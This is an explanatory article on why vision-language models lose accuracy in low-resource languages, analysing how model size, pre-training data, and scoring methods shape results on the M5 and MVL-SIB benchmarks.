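# Why large vision-language models perform worse on low-resource languages, and how accuracy depends on model size and pre-training data per language

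## Vision-language models, low-resource languages and how accuracy is compared

A large vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. VLMs answer questions more accurately when they have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and when more training data was available in the language of the question. *MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) found both relationships in a test covering 205 languages. In some languages accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, as it did in the test for N'Koo, a written language of West Africa with its own alphabet.

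### From a Swahili question to an answer

Most openly available VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a text model (the language backbone), and a small network that connects the two. Developers train the language backbone on text alone before adding images.

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a farmyard and types *Kuna mbuzi wangapi kwenye picha?* ("How many goats are in the picture?"). In the widely copied LLaVA design, which Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Centurio*, used for their experiments, the model then goes through these steps:

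1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers, each describing part of the image. The language of the question makes no difference here.
2. The connector, a network of two layers, converts those vectors into the format that the backbone uses for words. The results are called visual tokens.
3. The tokeniser splits the Swahili sentence into text tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually needs more fragments for a low-resource language than for English.
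4. The backbone takes the visual tokens and the text tokens as one sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next.
5. The model outputs a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete: *watatu*, "three".

Models differ in how they pass the image to the backbone. Qwen2-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring visual tokens into one before the backbone processes them, and some older designs feed the image into the backbone through separate layers. But the backbone does nearly all of the language processing in all of them. Schneider and Sitaram (2024), in *M5*, therefore expected VLMs to inherit text models' weakness in languages other than English, and built a benchmark of 41 languages to check.

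Swahili can be scarce at three points in the training of such a model, the first of which is text pre-training. If the backbone's training text contains little Swahili, the model may never learn to link *mbuzi* reliably with goats. Model size may also matter here, because all the languages share the same parameters, and adding languages to a model of fixed size can lower its accuracy in each (the "curse of multilinguality").

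The model is next trained on image-text data. Geigle and colleagues used 1.3 million detailed image captions at this stage. English captions teach the model to associate pictures of goats with the word "goat". Whether that association carries over to the Swahili word *mbuzi* depends on how closely the backbone already relates the two words. Swahili captions would teach the association directly, but captions in low-resource languages are rare. *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild* (Alam, Chowdhury and Prince, 2026) lists the scarcity of paired text and images among the main obstacles for these languages, and describes datasets and models as still heavily centred on English.

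Instruction data consist of questions and tasks about images, paired with good answers. Geigle and colleagues used 0.77 million of these examples. They note that most VLMs have been trained on instruction examples only in English. These models can fail to follow instructions in other languages, or reply in the wrong language, even when the backbone handles those languages well in text.

Researchers measure whether a model replies in the right language separately from whether it understands the question. Language fidelity is the share of a model's answers that are in the requested language. Schneider and Sitaram estimated it by running a language-identification program on image captions written by models. They chose captions because a program cannot reliably identify the language of a single word. How much fidelity affects accuracy depends on the test. If a model is asked in a language other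 than English how many goats are in an image, and it counts them correctly but answers "three", it would be right on xGQA, a benchmark with questions in eight languages and answers only in English. It would be wrong on MaXM, where the answer must be in the language of the question. On a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter, fidelity has little effect on accuracy.

Some of the experiments on low-resource languages use a different kind of model, the contrastive encoder. CLIP and SigLIP are the best-known examples. A contrastive encoder has one network for images and another for text, and each produces a single vector for its input. During training, developers show it matching and non-matching pairs of images and captions, and adjust both networks so that matching pairs get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

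cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To answer a multiple-choice question, the program computes the similarity between the image and each option and picks the option with the highest score. Schmidt and colleagues tested a multilingual SigLIP model this way, averaging the similarities when a question had several reference images. A contrastive encoder cannot write an answer, and it has no separately trained language backbone, so what it learns of Swahili usually comes from Swahili captions. This makes it useful for studying image-text data in isolation. Many VLMs, including those of Geigle and colleagues, take their image encoder from a contrastive model.

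### What "low-resource" means

There is no agreed definition of a low-resource language. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for one, and points out that having few speakers does not make a language low-resource, since Finnish has few speakers but plenty of data. Languages with many speakers can also lack data. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers, one of which had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the other 5,500.

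Most of the studies of VLMs start from the six classes of languages that Joshi and colleagues drew up. For each language, they counted the labelled datasets (text or speech annotated for some task) in two large catalogues, and the Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for unlabelled text. Each dataset counted as one, whatever its size.

| Class | Data available in 2020 | Examples | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
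| 5 | Abundant text and many labelled datasets | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% |
| 4 | Abundant text, fewer labelled datasets | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 0.72% |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | Indonesian, Hebrew, Cebuano | 1.13% |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu | 0.76% |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 8.93% |
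| 0 | Virtually no text | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 88.17% |

The bottom class, class 0, holds 2,191 languages with about a billion speakers in total. Other researchers revised the classes in 2022, but the top and bottom classes changed little. According to *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), class 5 still had only seven languages, and the typical class 0 language had no resources on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models.

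Labelled datasets mattered a great deal in 2020 but matter less for a model trained mostly on raw text, so Schmidt and colleagues rearranged the classes by Wikipedia size in *MVL-SIB*. Class 1 languages have larger Wikipedias on average than class 2 languages, so the two swapped places. They then merged class 2 with class 0 to form the lowest tier, tier 1, and merged classes 4 and 5 to form tier 4, with English set apart. Geigle and colleagues kept the original order in *Centurio*, from T5 down to T1. Similar tier labels therefore cover different languages in the two papers. Swahili, in class 2, is in the second-lowest tier in *Centurio* but in the lowest in *MVL-SIB*, alongside languages with virtually no text. Telugu, in class 1, is in the lowest tier in *Centurio*, while *MVL-SIB* puts class 1 languages in its second-lowest.

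A class can also be a poor guide to an individual language in it. The Swahili Wikipedia has well over 100,000 articles and the Bhojpuri Wikipedia fewer than 10,000, yet the swap puts Bhojpuri's class above Swahili's.

Counting Wikipedia articles in each language would avoid that problem, but article counts can overstate how much varied text a model could learn from. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is the standard example. Its Wikipedia is the second largest, behind English, with 6.1 million articles, about twice as many as German. Automatic programs created nearly all of them, and the edition has around 245 active users. Joshi and colleagues put Cebuano in class 3, which is surely a better indication of how much varied text is available than its article count.

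A third measure is a language's share of the web, which is arguably the closest to what goes into a backbone, since developers take much of their training text from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of web pages, reports the main language of each page it collects. Its detection software can identify 160 languages, so its statistics leave out most of the world's 7,000 or so. Even the share of English depends on the method. W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* puts it at 49.7% of the websites whose language the company could determine. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) gives 22% of pages, based on a sample of the million most visited sites and a program designed to allow for sites that exist in several languages. For languages with very small shares, the figures are too coarse to be of much use. W3Techs' *Usage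 of Swahili as content language broken down by server-side programming languages* (2026) gives Swahili "less than 0.1%" of websites, but a language with a hundredth as much text would get the same figure.

Some researchers combine several measures. *MaXIFE* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, sorts 23 languages into high, medium and low resource levels by number of speakers, digital infrastructure, available software and how easily data from related languages can help, with adjustments by linguists and native speakers. French ranks high partly because good French language models exist. Such a combined ranking describes a language's general situation well, but it is less useful for explaining model accuracy because it already takes the quality of existing models into account, which almost guarantees that it will correlate with the quality of new ones.

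Developers rarely publish how many tokens, captions and instructions in a given language, such as Swahili, went into a model, so researchers use proxies. One exception is mBLIP, an open VLM whose training data distribution over 96 languages is public. For OpenAI's GPT-4V, Schneider and Sitaram could only infer from the small gap between English and other languages that its training might have been multilingual. The proxies are good enough to separate Japanese from Zulu. They are much less useful for judging which of two languages a model had more of within the lowest tiers, where Wikipedia and the web both contain very little.

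### Scores, guessing and comparable tests

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. Schneider and Sitaram created two tests with different chance levels. In M5-VGR, the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true or false, so the chance level is 50%. In M5-VLOD, it must find the one photograph out of five that a statement does not fit, so the chance level is 20%. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on M5-VGR but 30 percentage points above chance on M5-VLOD.

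A simple correction puts scores on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

corrected score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Correcting for chance matters most when comparing large and small models. In an invented four-option test, a large model scores 85% in English and 55% in Swahili, while a small model scores 40% and 32.5%. The raw gap is 30 points for the large model and 7.5 for the small one, so the small model looks much more even across the two languages. After correction, the large model scores 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, and the small model scores 20% and 10%. Both lose half of their above-chance performance in Swahili. The small model's raw gap is narrower only because its English score is closer to chance.

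The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, but real models often don't. They may favour one letter, or write something that the scoring program cannot match to any option. CogVLM, one of the models in *M5*, got 10% in English on the five-option test, which is half the chance level. The formula corrects this to −12.5.

Small samples are a bigger problem. M5-VGR has 120 questions per language, so a model that guesses at random will score between about 41% and 59% on it 95% of the time. On *MVL-SIB*, which has 3,012 four-option questions per language, that range is roughly 23.5% to 26.5%. Correcting for chance does not help, because it scales up the random error along with the score, doubling the error on a true-or-false test. When two languages score near chance on a small test, a difference of a few points between them is best ignored.

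It also matters whether the questions are the same in every language, as they are in a parallel test set. *MVL-SIB* uses sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals translated into over 200 languages, and pairs them with the same images throughout, so a lower score in Zulu than in German cannot come from harder subject matter. However, the content is limited to what English Wikipedia covered, some of the images lean towards Western settings, and a poor translation would lower the model's score. Schmidt and colleagues also kept the task instructions in English, so their scores measure how well a model matches foreign sentences to images, but not whether it can follow instructions in those languages.

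In a non-parallel test set, each language has its own questions. For M5-VGR, native speakers wrote statements about pairs of household photographs, with at least one photograph in each pair from a region where people speak their language. These statements are closer to what those speakers might ask about. But a low score in Amharic could reflect the language, unfamiliar objects in the photographs, or an annotator who wrote harder statements, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

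Even a perfect parallel test would show only a correlation between accuracy and data, and languages with little data also differ from English in other ways. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 categories in a database of grammatical features occur only in languages of classes 0 to 2. Amharic has nine of these features, while Arabic, a related language, has none. In an older test of matching sentences across languages, the error rate when matching from English was 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as an effect of grammar. It may be, but the Arabic Wikipedia has some 1.3 million articles and the Amharic one about 16,000, so data volume could explain the difference just as well. The effects of script, distance from English and the tokeniser are also hard to separate from that of data volume.

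The effect of model size is also hard to isolate. Models of different sizes usually come from different developers and have different training data. Even models in the same family can differ in more than parameter count. For example, InternVL 2.5 models use one of two backbones and an image encoder of either 300 million or 6 billion parameters, depending on their size. To separate the causes, researchers have to train models themselves and vary one thing at a time. Geigle and colleagues did this by adding languages to the training mix in steps while keeping the total amount of data fixed.

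## M5: eighteen models, 41 languages and a weak effect of size

*M5* was the first broad comparison of generative VLMs across languages. Schneider and Sitaram tested 18 models released up to March 2024. Sixteen were open models with 3.4 to 40 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, whose sizes are not public. Newer models have replaced all 18, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still cite *M5* for its finding that larger models did little better than smaller ones.

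The benchmark combines six older datasets with two new ones, M5-VGR and M5-VLOD. The table gives the models' average score on each dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Task | Languages | Guessing | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGQA | Answer a question, in English | 8 | – | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MaXM | Answer a question, in its own language | 7 | – | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| XVNLI | Decide whether a statement follows from an image | 5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
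| MaRVL | True or false, two images | 5, plus translated English | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| M5-VGR | True or false, two photographs | 12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| M5-VLOD | Find the odd one out of five photographs | 12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| xFlickrCO | Write a caption | 8 | – | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| XM3600 | Write a caption | 36 | – | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Across all eight datasets, the average score was 0.63 in English and 0.47 in other languages. Unlike the other rows, the two caption rows use BERTScore, which compares the model's caption with a human one using a text encoder, and its values are not really comparable between languages. Without the captions, the averages are about 0.54 and 0.41, so the gap narrows from 0.16 to about 0.13.

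### Results by language

The two new datasets cover the same 12 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu (all in class 2 of the Joshi scheme) and Berber (class 0), which *M5* presents in its native Tifinagh script. The photographs show everyday objects such as toothbrushes, cooking pots and front doors.

On M5-VGR, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, the models averaged 0.73 in English, 0.69 in Russian and 0.68 in German. They averaged 0.53 in Amharic and Hausa, 0.52 in Swahili and Zulu, and 0.49 in Berber. GPT-4V did much better than average in class 2 languages, scoring 0.93 in Hausa, 0.83 in Zulu and 0.82 in Amharic, compared with 0.88 in English. The Hausa statements may have been easier than the English ones. In Berber, GPT-4V scored 0.47.

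Four LLaVA models and Yi-VL 34B, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, all scored 0.36 or 0.37 in Zulu and 0.42 in Hausa. The most likely reason for such similar scores is that the models gave the same answer, yes or no, to nearly every statement in those languages, so their scores depended only on how many of the statements were true. If so, a model that always gave the opposite answer would have scored about 0.64 in Zulu. Gemini Pro Vision's 0.66 in Zulu is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. GPT-4V's 0.93 in Hausa, however, is far higher than a model could score by always giving the same answer.

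Individual models' scores on Berber also varied oddly, from 0.17 for Qwen-VL to 0.69 for OmniLMM 12B. Both are well outside the range that guessing would produce, even on so small a test. It seems unlikely that OmniLMM could read Berber when GPT-4V could not. Qwen-VL's score of 0.17 on a true-or-false test probably means that many of its replies were neither yes nor no.

M5-VLOD was too hard for the open models in every language. They scored between 0.10 and 0.28 in English. Most of them accept only one image, so Schneider and Sitaram combined the five photographs into one picture, which probably lowered their scores. GPT-4V scored 0.70 in English and averaged 0.42 in the other languages, while Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.52 and 0.36. Both scored close to 0.20 in Berber.

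### Accuracy and parameter count

For each dataset, Schneider and Sitaram plotted scores against parameter count and fitted one regression line for English and another for the remaining languages. Most lines were fairly flat. The exceptions were the English lines on M5-VGR and M5-VLOD, where larger models did considerably better. Both datasets were new, and Schneider and Sitaram concluded that larger models generalise better to unseen data.

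*M5* concludes that larger models "do not necessarily outperform smaller ones in a multilingual setting". *DRISHTIKON* (2025), a benchmark on Indian culture, makes a stronger claim, citing *M5* as showing that larger models "often underperform" smaller ones in low-resource settings. The flat lines in *M5* do not support that claim.

Even the weaker claim depends heavily on which models were in the sample. Only three of the open models have more than 20 billion parameters, and all three use a version of the same backbone, Yi-34B, which the Chinese company 01.AI trained mainly on English and Chinese. The upper end of every regression line therefore depends on one text model that was not designed for Hausa or Hebrew. Two mBLIP models at the lower end, with 4.8 and 8.2 billion parameters, were built specifically to handle many languages. This mix of models would flatten the lines even if size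 itself had a strong effect.

In a rough check of the published scores, the correlation between parameter count and average non-English score on MaXM is about 0.34 across the 16 open models. It rises to about 0.60 without the two mBLIP models. On xGQA, the correlation is about 0.60 with all 16 models included, and the fitted line has a modest slope of some 3 percentage points for every additional 10 billion parameters.

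The way parameters are counted may also hide some of the effect of size. *M5* uses each model's total, including the image encoder and connector. CogVLM therefore counts as a 17.6-billion-parameter model, although its language backbone has only 6.7 billion. It had the lowest score of all on MaXM outside English, 0.02, and this pulls the trend line down at 17.6 billion parameters rather than at 6.7 billion.

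Scores near chance can also hide an effect of size on some datasets. If a 7-billion-parameter model and a 34-billion-parameter model both give fixed answers in Zulu, their scores will be equal whatever else the larger one has learned. This could explain the flat non-English line on M5-VLOD and much of the flat trend in low-resource languages on M5-VGR. It can't explain the results on xGQA or MaXM, where models have to generate the answer and the open models' non-English averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 and from 0.02 to 0.42, respectively.

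Training data may also help explain why English accuracy on xGQA rose little with model size. LLaVA 1.5 was trained on GQA, the English dataset from which xGQA was translated, and its 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.62 in English. That left little room for larger models to do better, and made LLaVA's gap between English and other languages look wider.

In *M5*, LLaVA 1.6 comes closest to a comparison of sizes within one model family. Its non-English average rose from 0.43 at 7 billion parameters to 0.48 at 13 billion and 0.53 at 34 billion. The larger size probably caused this increase, but English scores rose as well, so the gap to English stayed at about 0.15. The comparison doesn't fully isolate size, because the largest version has a different backbone from the other two.

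### The two mBLIP models

The mBLIP models had some of the smallest gaps between English and other languages, at 0.07 for the 4.8-billion-parameter version and 0.09 for the 8.2-billion-parameter version. The gap was 0.14 for LLaVA 1.6 34B and 0.15 for InternVL V1.2+, the largest open model. Part of the difference comes from mBLIP's weaker English scores, which averaged 0.60 and 0.58, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for the two large models. But the smaller mBLIP also scored 0.54 outside English, almost the same as InternVL's 0.55, with an eighth of the parameters.

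Schneider and Sitaram attributed the small gaps to multimodal training data in 96 languages. To make those data, Geigle, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *mBLIP*, machine-translated English captions and questions into 95 other languages, in proportion to each language's share of a large web corpus. They then used these data to connect an existing image encoder to two multilingual text models, mT0-XL and BLOOMZ-7B. Since both versions of mBLIP learned from the same translated data, comparing them shows how much the text model matters.

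On M5-VGR, the mT0 version of mBLIP beat the BLOOMZ version by much more in three languages missing from the corpus behind BLOOMZ than in the languages it covers. *BLOOM* (2022) lists the languages of that corpus, which include five of the 12 in M5-VGR: English, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Zulu. In these five, the mT0 version was ahead by only 3 to 7 points. It was ahead by 35 points in Amharic, 45 in Hausa and 29 in Thai, which are not on the list. In Hausa it scored 0.87, while the BLOOMZ version scored 0.42, the same as the models that seem to have given a fixed answer. The corpus behind mT0 did include Hausa and Amharic, with 0.2 and 0.3 billion tokens respectively, according to *mT5* (2020).

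The BLOOM corpus contains small amounts of text in languages that its developers did not choose. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) estimates their shares at 0.21% for German, 0.03% for Russian and 0.006% for Thai. The mT0 version's lead grows as the share shrinks, from 7 points in German to 15 in Russian and 29 in Thai. Three languages are too few to prove much, and German also has the advantage of resembling English, but the pattern is what one would expect if text pre-training were the main influence.

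The comparison is imperfect because the mT0 backbone also differs in architecture and was trained on almost three times as much text overall. But those advantages should help in every language, and the lead was small in the languages that BLOOM covered. Size can't explain the lead either, because mT0-XL is the smaller of the two backbones.

Geigle and colleagues found similar evidence when they retrained mBLIP with a more even mix of languages, cutting English from 44% of the examples to 8% and raising Lao from 0.003% to 0.3%. Scores rose slightly for low-resource languages and fell slightly for high-resource ones, and the average caption score outside English rose from 25.0 to 25.9. They suggested that the backbone's much larger text pre-training, rather than their own multimodal data, determines how well the model does in each language.

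The best evidence in *M5* about the effect of size comes from individual languages. InternVL V1.2+, with 40 billion parameters, scored 0.54 in Hausa and 0.51 in Amharic, while the mBLIP model with fewer than 5 billion scored 0.87 and 0.81. InternVL's larger size did not make up for a backbone trained on little data in these languages.

### Faults in the scoring

After removing capitals and punctuation, *M5* marks an answer as correct if it matches the reference answer, or begins or ends with it. If the reference is "three birds", "There are three birds." is marked correct, but "There are three birds in the image." is marked wrong.

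GPT-4V often answered xGQA questions with a short sentence instead of a word, and scored 0.45 in English, well below the 0.62 of LLaVA 1.5 7B. Because it lost marks in English and other languages alike, the gap between them was only 0.04. On M5-VLOD, where the answer is a single letter, the gap was 0.28. GPT-4V's overall gap of 0.09, which Schneider and Sitaram took as a sign of multilingual training, is therefore probably too low. The lost marks cannot explain the flat lines among the open models, since GPT-4V isn't one of them and its size is unknown.

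Many researchers now use other language models to judge answers. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that exact matching often rejects answers that people would accept. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) used three models to judge correctness separately from formatting, and the three agreed almost perfectly. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) checks for an exact match first and has three models vote only on the remaining answers. Agreement on German doesn't guarantee reliable judging in Hausa, because a model that knows little Hausa may misread a correct answer.

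Captions are harder to score. *M5* reports its detailed caption results in chrF++, which counts the sequences of characters and words that a model's caption shares with a human one. On XM3600 the models averaged 27.1 in English, 5.1 in Japanese and 4.0 in Chinese. Japanese and Chinese are in class 5, yet the models scored lower in them than in Maori (10.7) and Quechua (7.9), which are in class 1. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and a single character can carry as much meaning as an English word, so there are fewer sequences to match.

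Captions in the wrong language can also score points on the metric. When asked for Turkish captions on xFlickrCO, BakLLaVA (7.6 billion parameters) wrote none in Turkish but still scored 9.5, presumably because English and Turkish share most of their alphabet. When asked for Japanese captions, it wrote none in Japanese and scored 0.06. Because of these faults, scores can't safely be compared between languages with different scripts. The faults are less likely to hide an effect of size, because they apply to all the models within any one language. However, they do reduce the differences between models in Chinese or Japanese to a few points.

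### Language fidelity

On average, the 18 models wrote 99% of their English captions in English, but only about two-thirds of their Japanese, Russian and Turkish captions in the language requested. Across the eight languages, both mBLIP models used the requested language for 99% of captions and GPT-4V for 98%, while BakLLaVA had the lowest rate, at 24%.

Schneider and Sitaram regarded fidelity as a sign of general language ability and correlated it with the models' scores. The correlation was 0.91 on xFlickrCO and 0.81 on XM3600, where a caption in the wrong language loses marks. It was 0.55 on MaXM, 0.34 on M5-VGR, 0.21 on xGQA and 0.14 on M5-VLOD. With 18 models, a correlation below about 0.47 could easily be due to chance, so the link is clear mainly on datasets that require answers in the right language.

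On MaXM the effect is at least partly causal. Geigle and colleagues trained a version of mBLIP with only English answers to one of its question sets. Its accuracy in the other six languages was 15.5%, compared with 41% for the normal version, because it mostly replied in English. Translating the answers in about a quarter of those examples was enough to prevent this.

### Later evidence on size

*GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of model sizes and found a strong correlation between size and performance, especially on the more complex tasks. It tested 31 models on cultural knowledge from 144 countries, and the open models ranged from 0.5 to 78 billion parameters. All the questions were in English, so the result shows that size helps with knowledge about under-represented places, but not whether it helps with their languages.

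For contrastive encoders, there is some evidence that a larger model may not help low-resource languages. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger multilingual CLIP model by how well the image regions they pick out agree across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the larger model, agreement rose by 0.03 to 0.04 in Arabic and Chinese but fell by 0.06 in Basque and 0.08 in Luxembourgish. It also fell slightly in Spanish, German and Italian, so scarce data cannot explain all of the declines.

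The amount of text available in a language seems to be a better predictor of accuracy. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tests how well models match images with captions that differ only in small details, in English and 13 other languages. The size of a language's web corpus predicted the drop in accuracy better than its similarity to English did, and every model did worst in Azerbaijani, the language with the least data.

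## MVL-SIB with the images removed: how much of the drop is language and how much is vision

A VLM that picks the wrong photograph for a Wolof sentence may have misunderstood the sentence, or understood it but failed to connect it to the photograph. To help separate these failures, Schmidt and colleagues ran the *MVL-SIB* tasks both with images and with a word in place of each image.

MVL-SIB has two tasks with images. In images-to-sentence, the model is given one, three or five photographs on a topic such as sports and chooses the sentence on that topic from four options. In sentences-to-image, it is given one, three or five sentences and chooses the matching photograph from four. As a control, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the photographs with the English name of their topic. Images-to-sentence became topic-to-sentence, in which the model chooses a sentence to match a single word. Sentences-to-image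 became sentences-to-topic, in which it chooses from four words. Guessing scores 25% on all four tasks. Schmidt and colleagues gave them to six VLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, InternVL 2.5 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion, and a Centurio model trained by Geigle and colleagues.

If accuracy in low-resource languages falls as much without images as with them, the drop comes from poor language understanding. If it falls only with images, the models can process the sentences but have trouble linking them to the images. A gap between the text-only and image versions in English, where language is no obstacle, shows a general weakness with images.

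The image encoder processes a photograph the same way whatever the language of the sentence, so a weak link between text and images need not come from the image encoder. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* kept the image encoder fixed and still found a gap between high- and low-resource languages, which must therefore come from the text side. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale, the gap was 0.11 with the smaller model and 0.14 with the larger one.

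### Results by tier

The table compares sentences-to-topic ("text") with sentences-to-image ("images") when the model reads five sentences. The retained share is the part of a model's above-chance text score that it keeps when the options are images:

retained share = (image score − 25) / (text score − 25)

These shares are calculated from the average scores that Schmidt and colleagues published.

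| Languages | InternVL 2.5 8B: text | Images | Retained share | GPT-4o-mini: text | Images | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 68.7 | 0.59 | 99.1 | 89.1 | 0.87 |
| Tier 4 | 98.3 | 61.6 | 0.50 | 99.3 | 88.6 | 0.86 |
| Tier 3 | 96.7 | 58.1 | 0.46 | 99.3 | 88.4 | 0.85 |
| Tier 2 | 86.9 | 49.7 | 0.40 | 95.7 | 82.7 | 0.82 |
| Tier 1 | 80.9 | 46.2 | 0.38 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 0.78 |

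In English, InternVL loses 30 points when it has to choose a photograph instead of a word, and GPT-4o-mini loses 10. Much of InternVL's trouble with images therefore has nothing to do with low-resource languages. Both models also do worse on the text task in the lower tiers, so language accounts for part of the drop too.

### Does support for images decline faster?

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that support for images declines more than support for text in lower-resource languages. Their main evidence was that the gap between text and images widens in the sentences-to-image task, especially with five sentences. From English to tier 1, the gap grows from 30.3 to 34.7 points for InternVL, from 28.9 to 33.2 for Qwen2-VL 7B, and from 10.0 to 14.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

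The gap widens less generally than their conclusion suggests. With five sentences, it narrows for the other three models, all of which score below 45% on the image task even in English. With one sentence, it narrows for all six models. For example, Qwen2-VL 7B's gap falls from 17.4 points in English to 15.6 in tier 1.

In images-to-sentence the gap usually narrows as well. With three photographs, InternVL 8B's falls from 19.1 points to 12.1:

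- English: 87.0 − 67.9 = 19.1
- Tier 1: 58.1 − 46.0 = 12.1

Schmidt and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the models' limited text support in these languages. GPT-4o-mini is an exception, with a gap that grows from 10.4 to 13.6.

A narrower gap may simply mean that there is less text performance to lose. InternVL's retained share still falls:

- English: (67.9 − 25) / (87.0 − 25) = 42.9 / 62.0 = 0.69
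- Tier 1: (46.0 − 25) / (58.1 − 25) = 21.0 / 33.1 = 0.63

The retained share is a fairer test than the gap. If a model misjudged the same proportion of images in every language, and guessed whenever it did, its gap would narrow in low-resource languages but its retained share would stay the same. A falling share therefore suggests that images cause extra difficulty in those languages. With five sentences, the share falls from English to tier 1 for all six models. In images-to-sentence with three photographs, it falls for four models and rises for the two smallest, Qwen2-VL 2B and InternVL 2.5 4B.

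### How much of the drop is language?

The same assumption gives a rough answer. If a model's retained share stayed at its English level, its tier 1 image score would fall only because its text score fell, and any further drop would be specific to images. For InternVL with five sentences, the expected tier 1 score is 25 + 0.59 × 55.9 = 58.0, but the actual score is 46.2. Of the 22.5-point drop from English, 10.7 points would then be due to language and 11.8 to the link with images.

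| Task | Model | Total drop, English to tier 1 | Due to language | Extra drop with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences-to-image, five sentences | InternVL 2.5 8B | 22.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.0 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Sentences-to-image, one sentence | InternVL 2.5 8B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 28.2 | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
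| Images-to-sentence, three images | InternVL 2.5 8B | 21.9 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | 23.4 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 12.2 | 5.6 |

On this estimate, language accounts for about half of the drop with five sentences and roughly 70% to 90% otherwise. Its share is smaller with five sentences because the extra sentences make the text task much easier. A model that can't understand one sentence may still recognise a word or a name in another. Going from one sentence to five raises InternVL's tier 1 text score by 22.6 points, but its image score by only 6.5. GPT-4o-mini gains 17.8 points on text and 15.5 on images, so it uses the extra sentences almost as well with images as without.

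### Ceilings and floors

Scores close to 100% hide differences between languages. InternVL's text score is 5.4 points lower in tier 4 than in English with one sentence, but only 0.7 points lower with five, because both scores are then almost perfect. The model may still be worse at the tier 4 languages, but the text task is too easy to show it. Its lower image score in tier 4 therefore looks more like a problem with images than it probably is.

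Scores close to 25% have the opposite effect and narrow the gap. On images-to-sentence with three photographs, Qwen2-VL 2B scores 34.8% in English, against 56.7% with text, a gap of 21.9 points. In tier 1 the gap is only 4.0 points, 29.0% against 33.0%, because the model can barely do either version. The retained share corrects for guessing, but it is unreliable here because it divides one small number by another.

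If we count errors instead, support for text declines faster than support for images. With five sentences, InternVL's text error rate rises from 1.0% in English to 19.1% in tier 1, a nineteenfold increase, while its image error rate rises from 31.3% to 53.8%, less than double. The retained share seems the better measure, because the image task requires the model to understand the sentences and then do something more. But the five-sentence results alone would be weak evidence for Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion. The one-sentence results are further from the ceiling and also support it, though with a smaller effect.

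### The gap in larger models

Schmidt and colleagues also tested larger models, in English and in three languages per tier whose scores were close to the tier's average. For sentences-to-image, the tier 1 languages were Jingpho, Luba-Kasai and Wolof. The table shows scores for the InternVL 2.5 family with three sentences, and the tier 1 scores are averages over those three languages.

| Parameters | English: text | English: images | Tier 1: text | Tier 1: images | Tier 1: gap |
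|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 98.0 | 44.5 | 80.5 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| 8 billion | 98.1 | 69.0 | 81.9 | 48.9 | 32.9 |
| 26 billion | 98.7 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 60.4 | 20.8 |
| 38 billion | 98.7 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| 78 billion | 98.9 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 74.0 | 11.9 |

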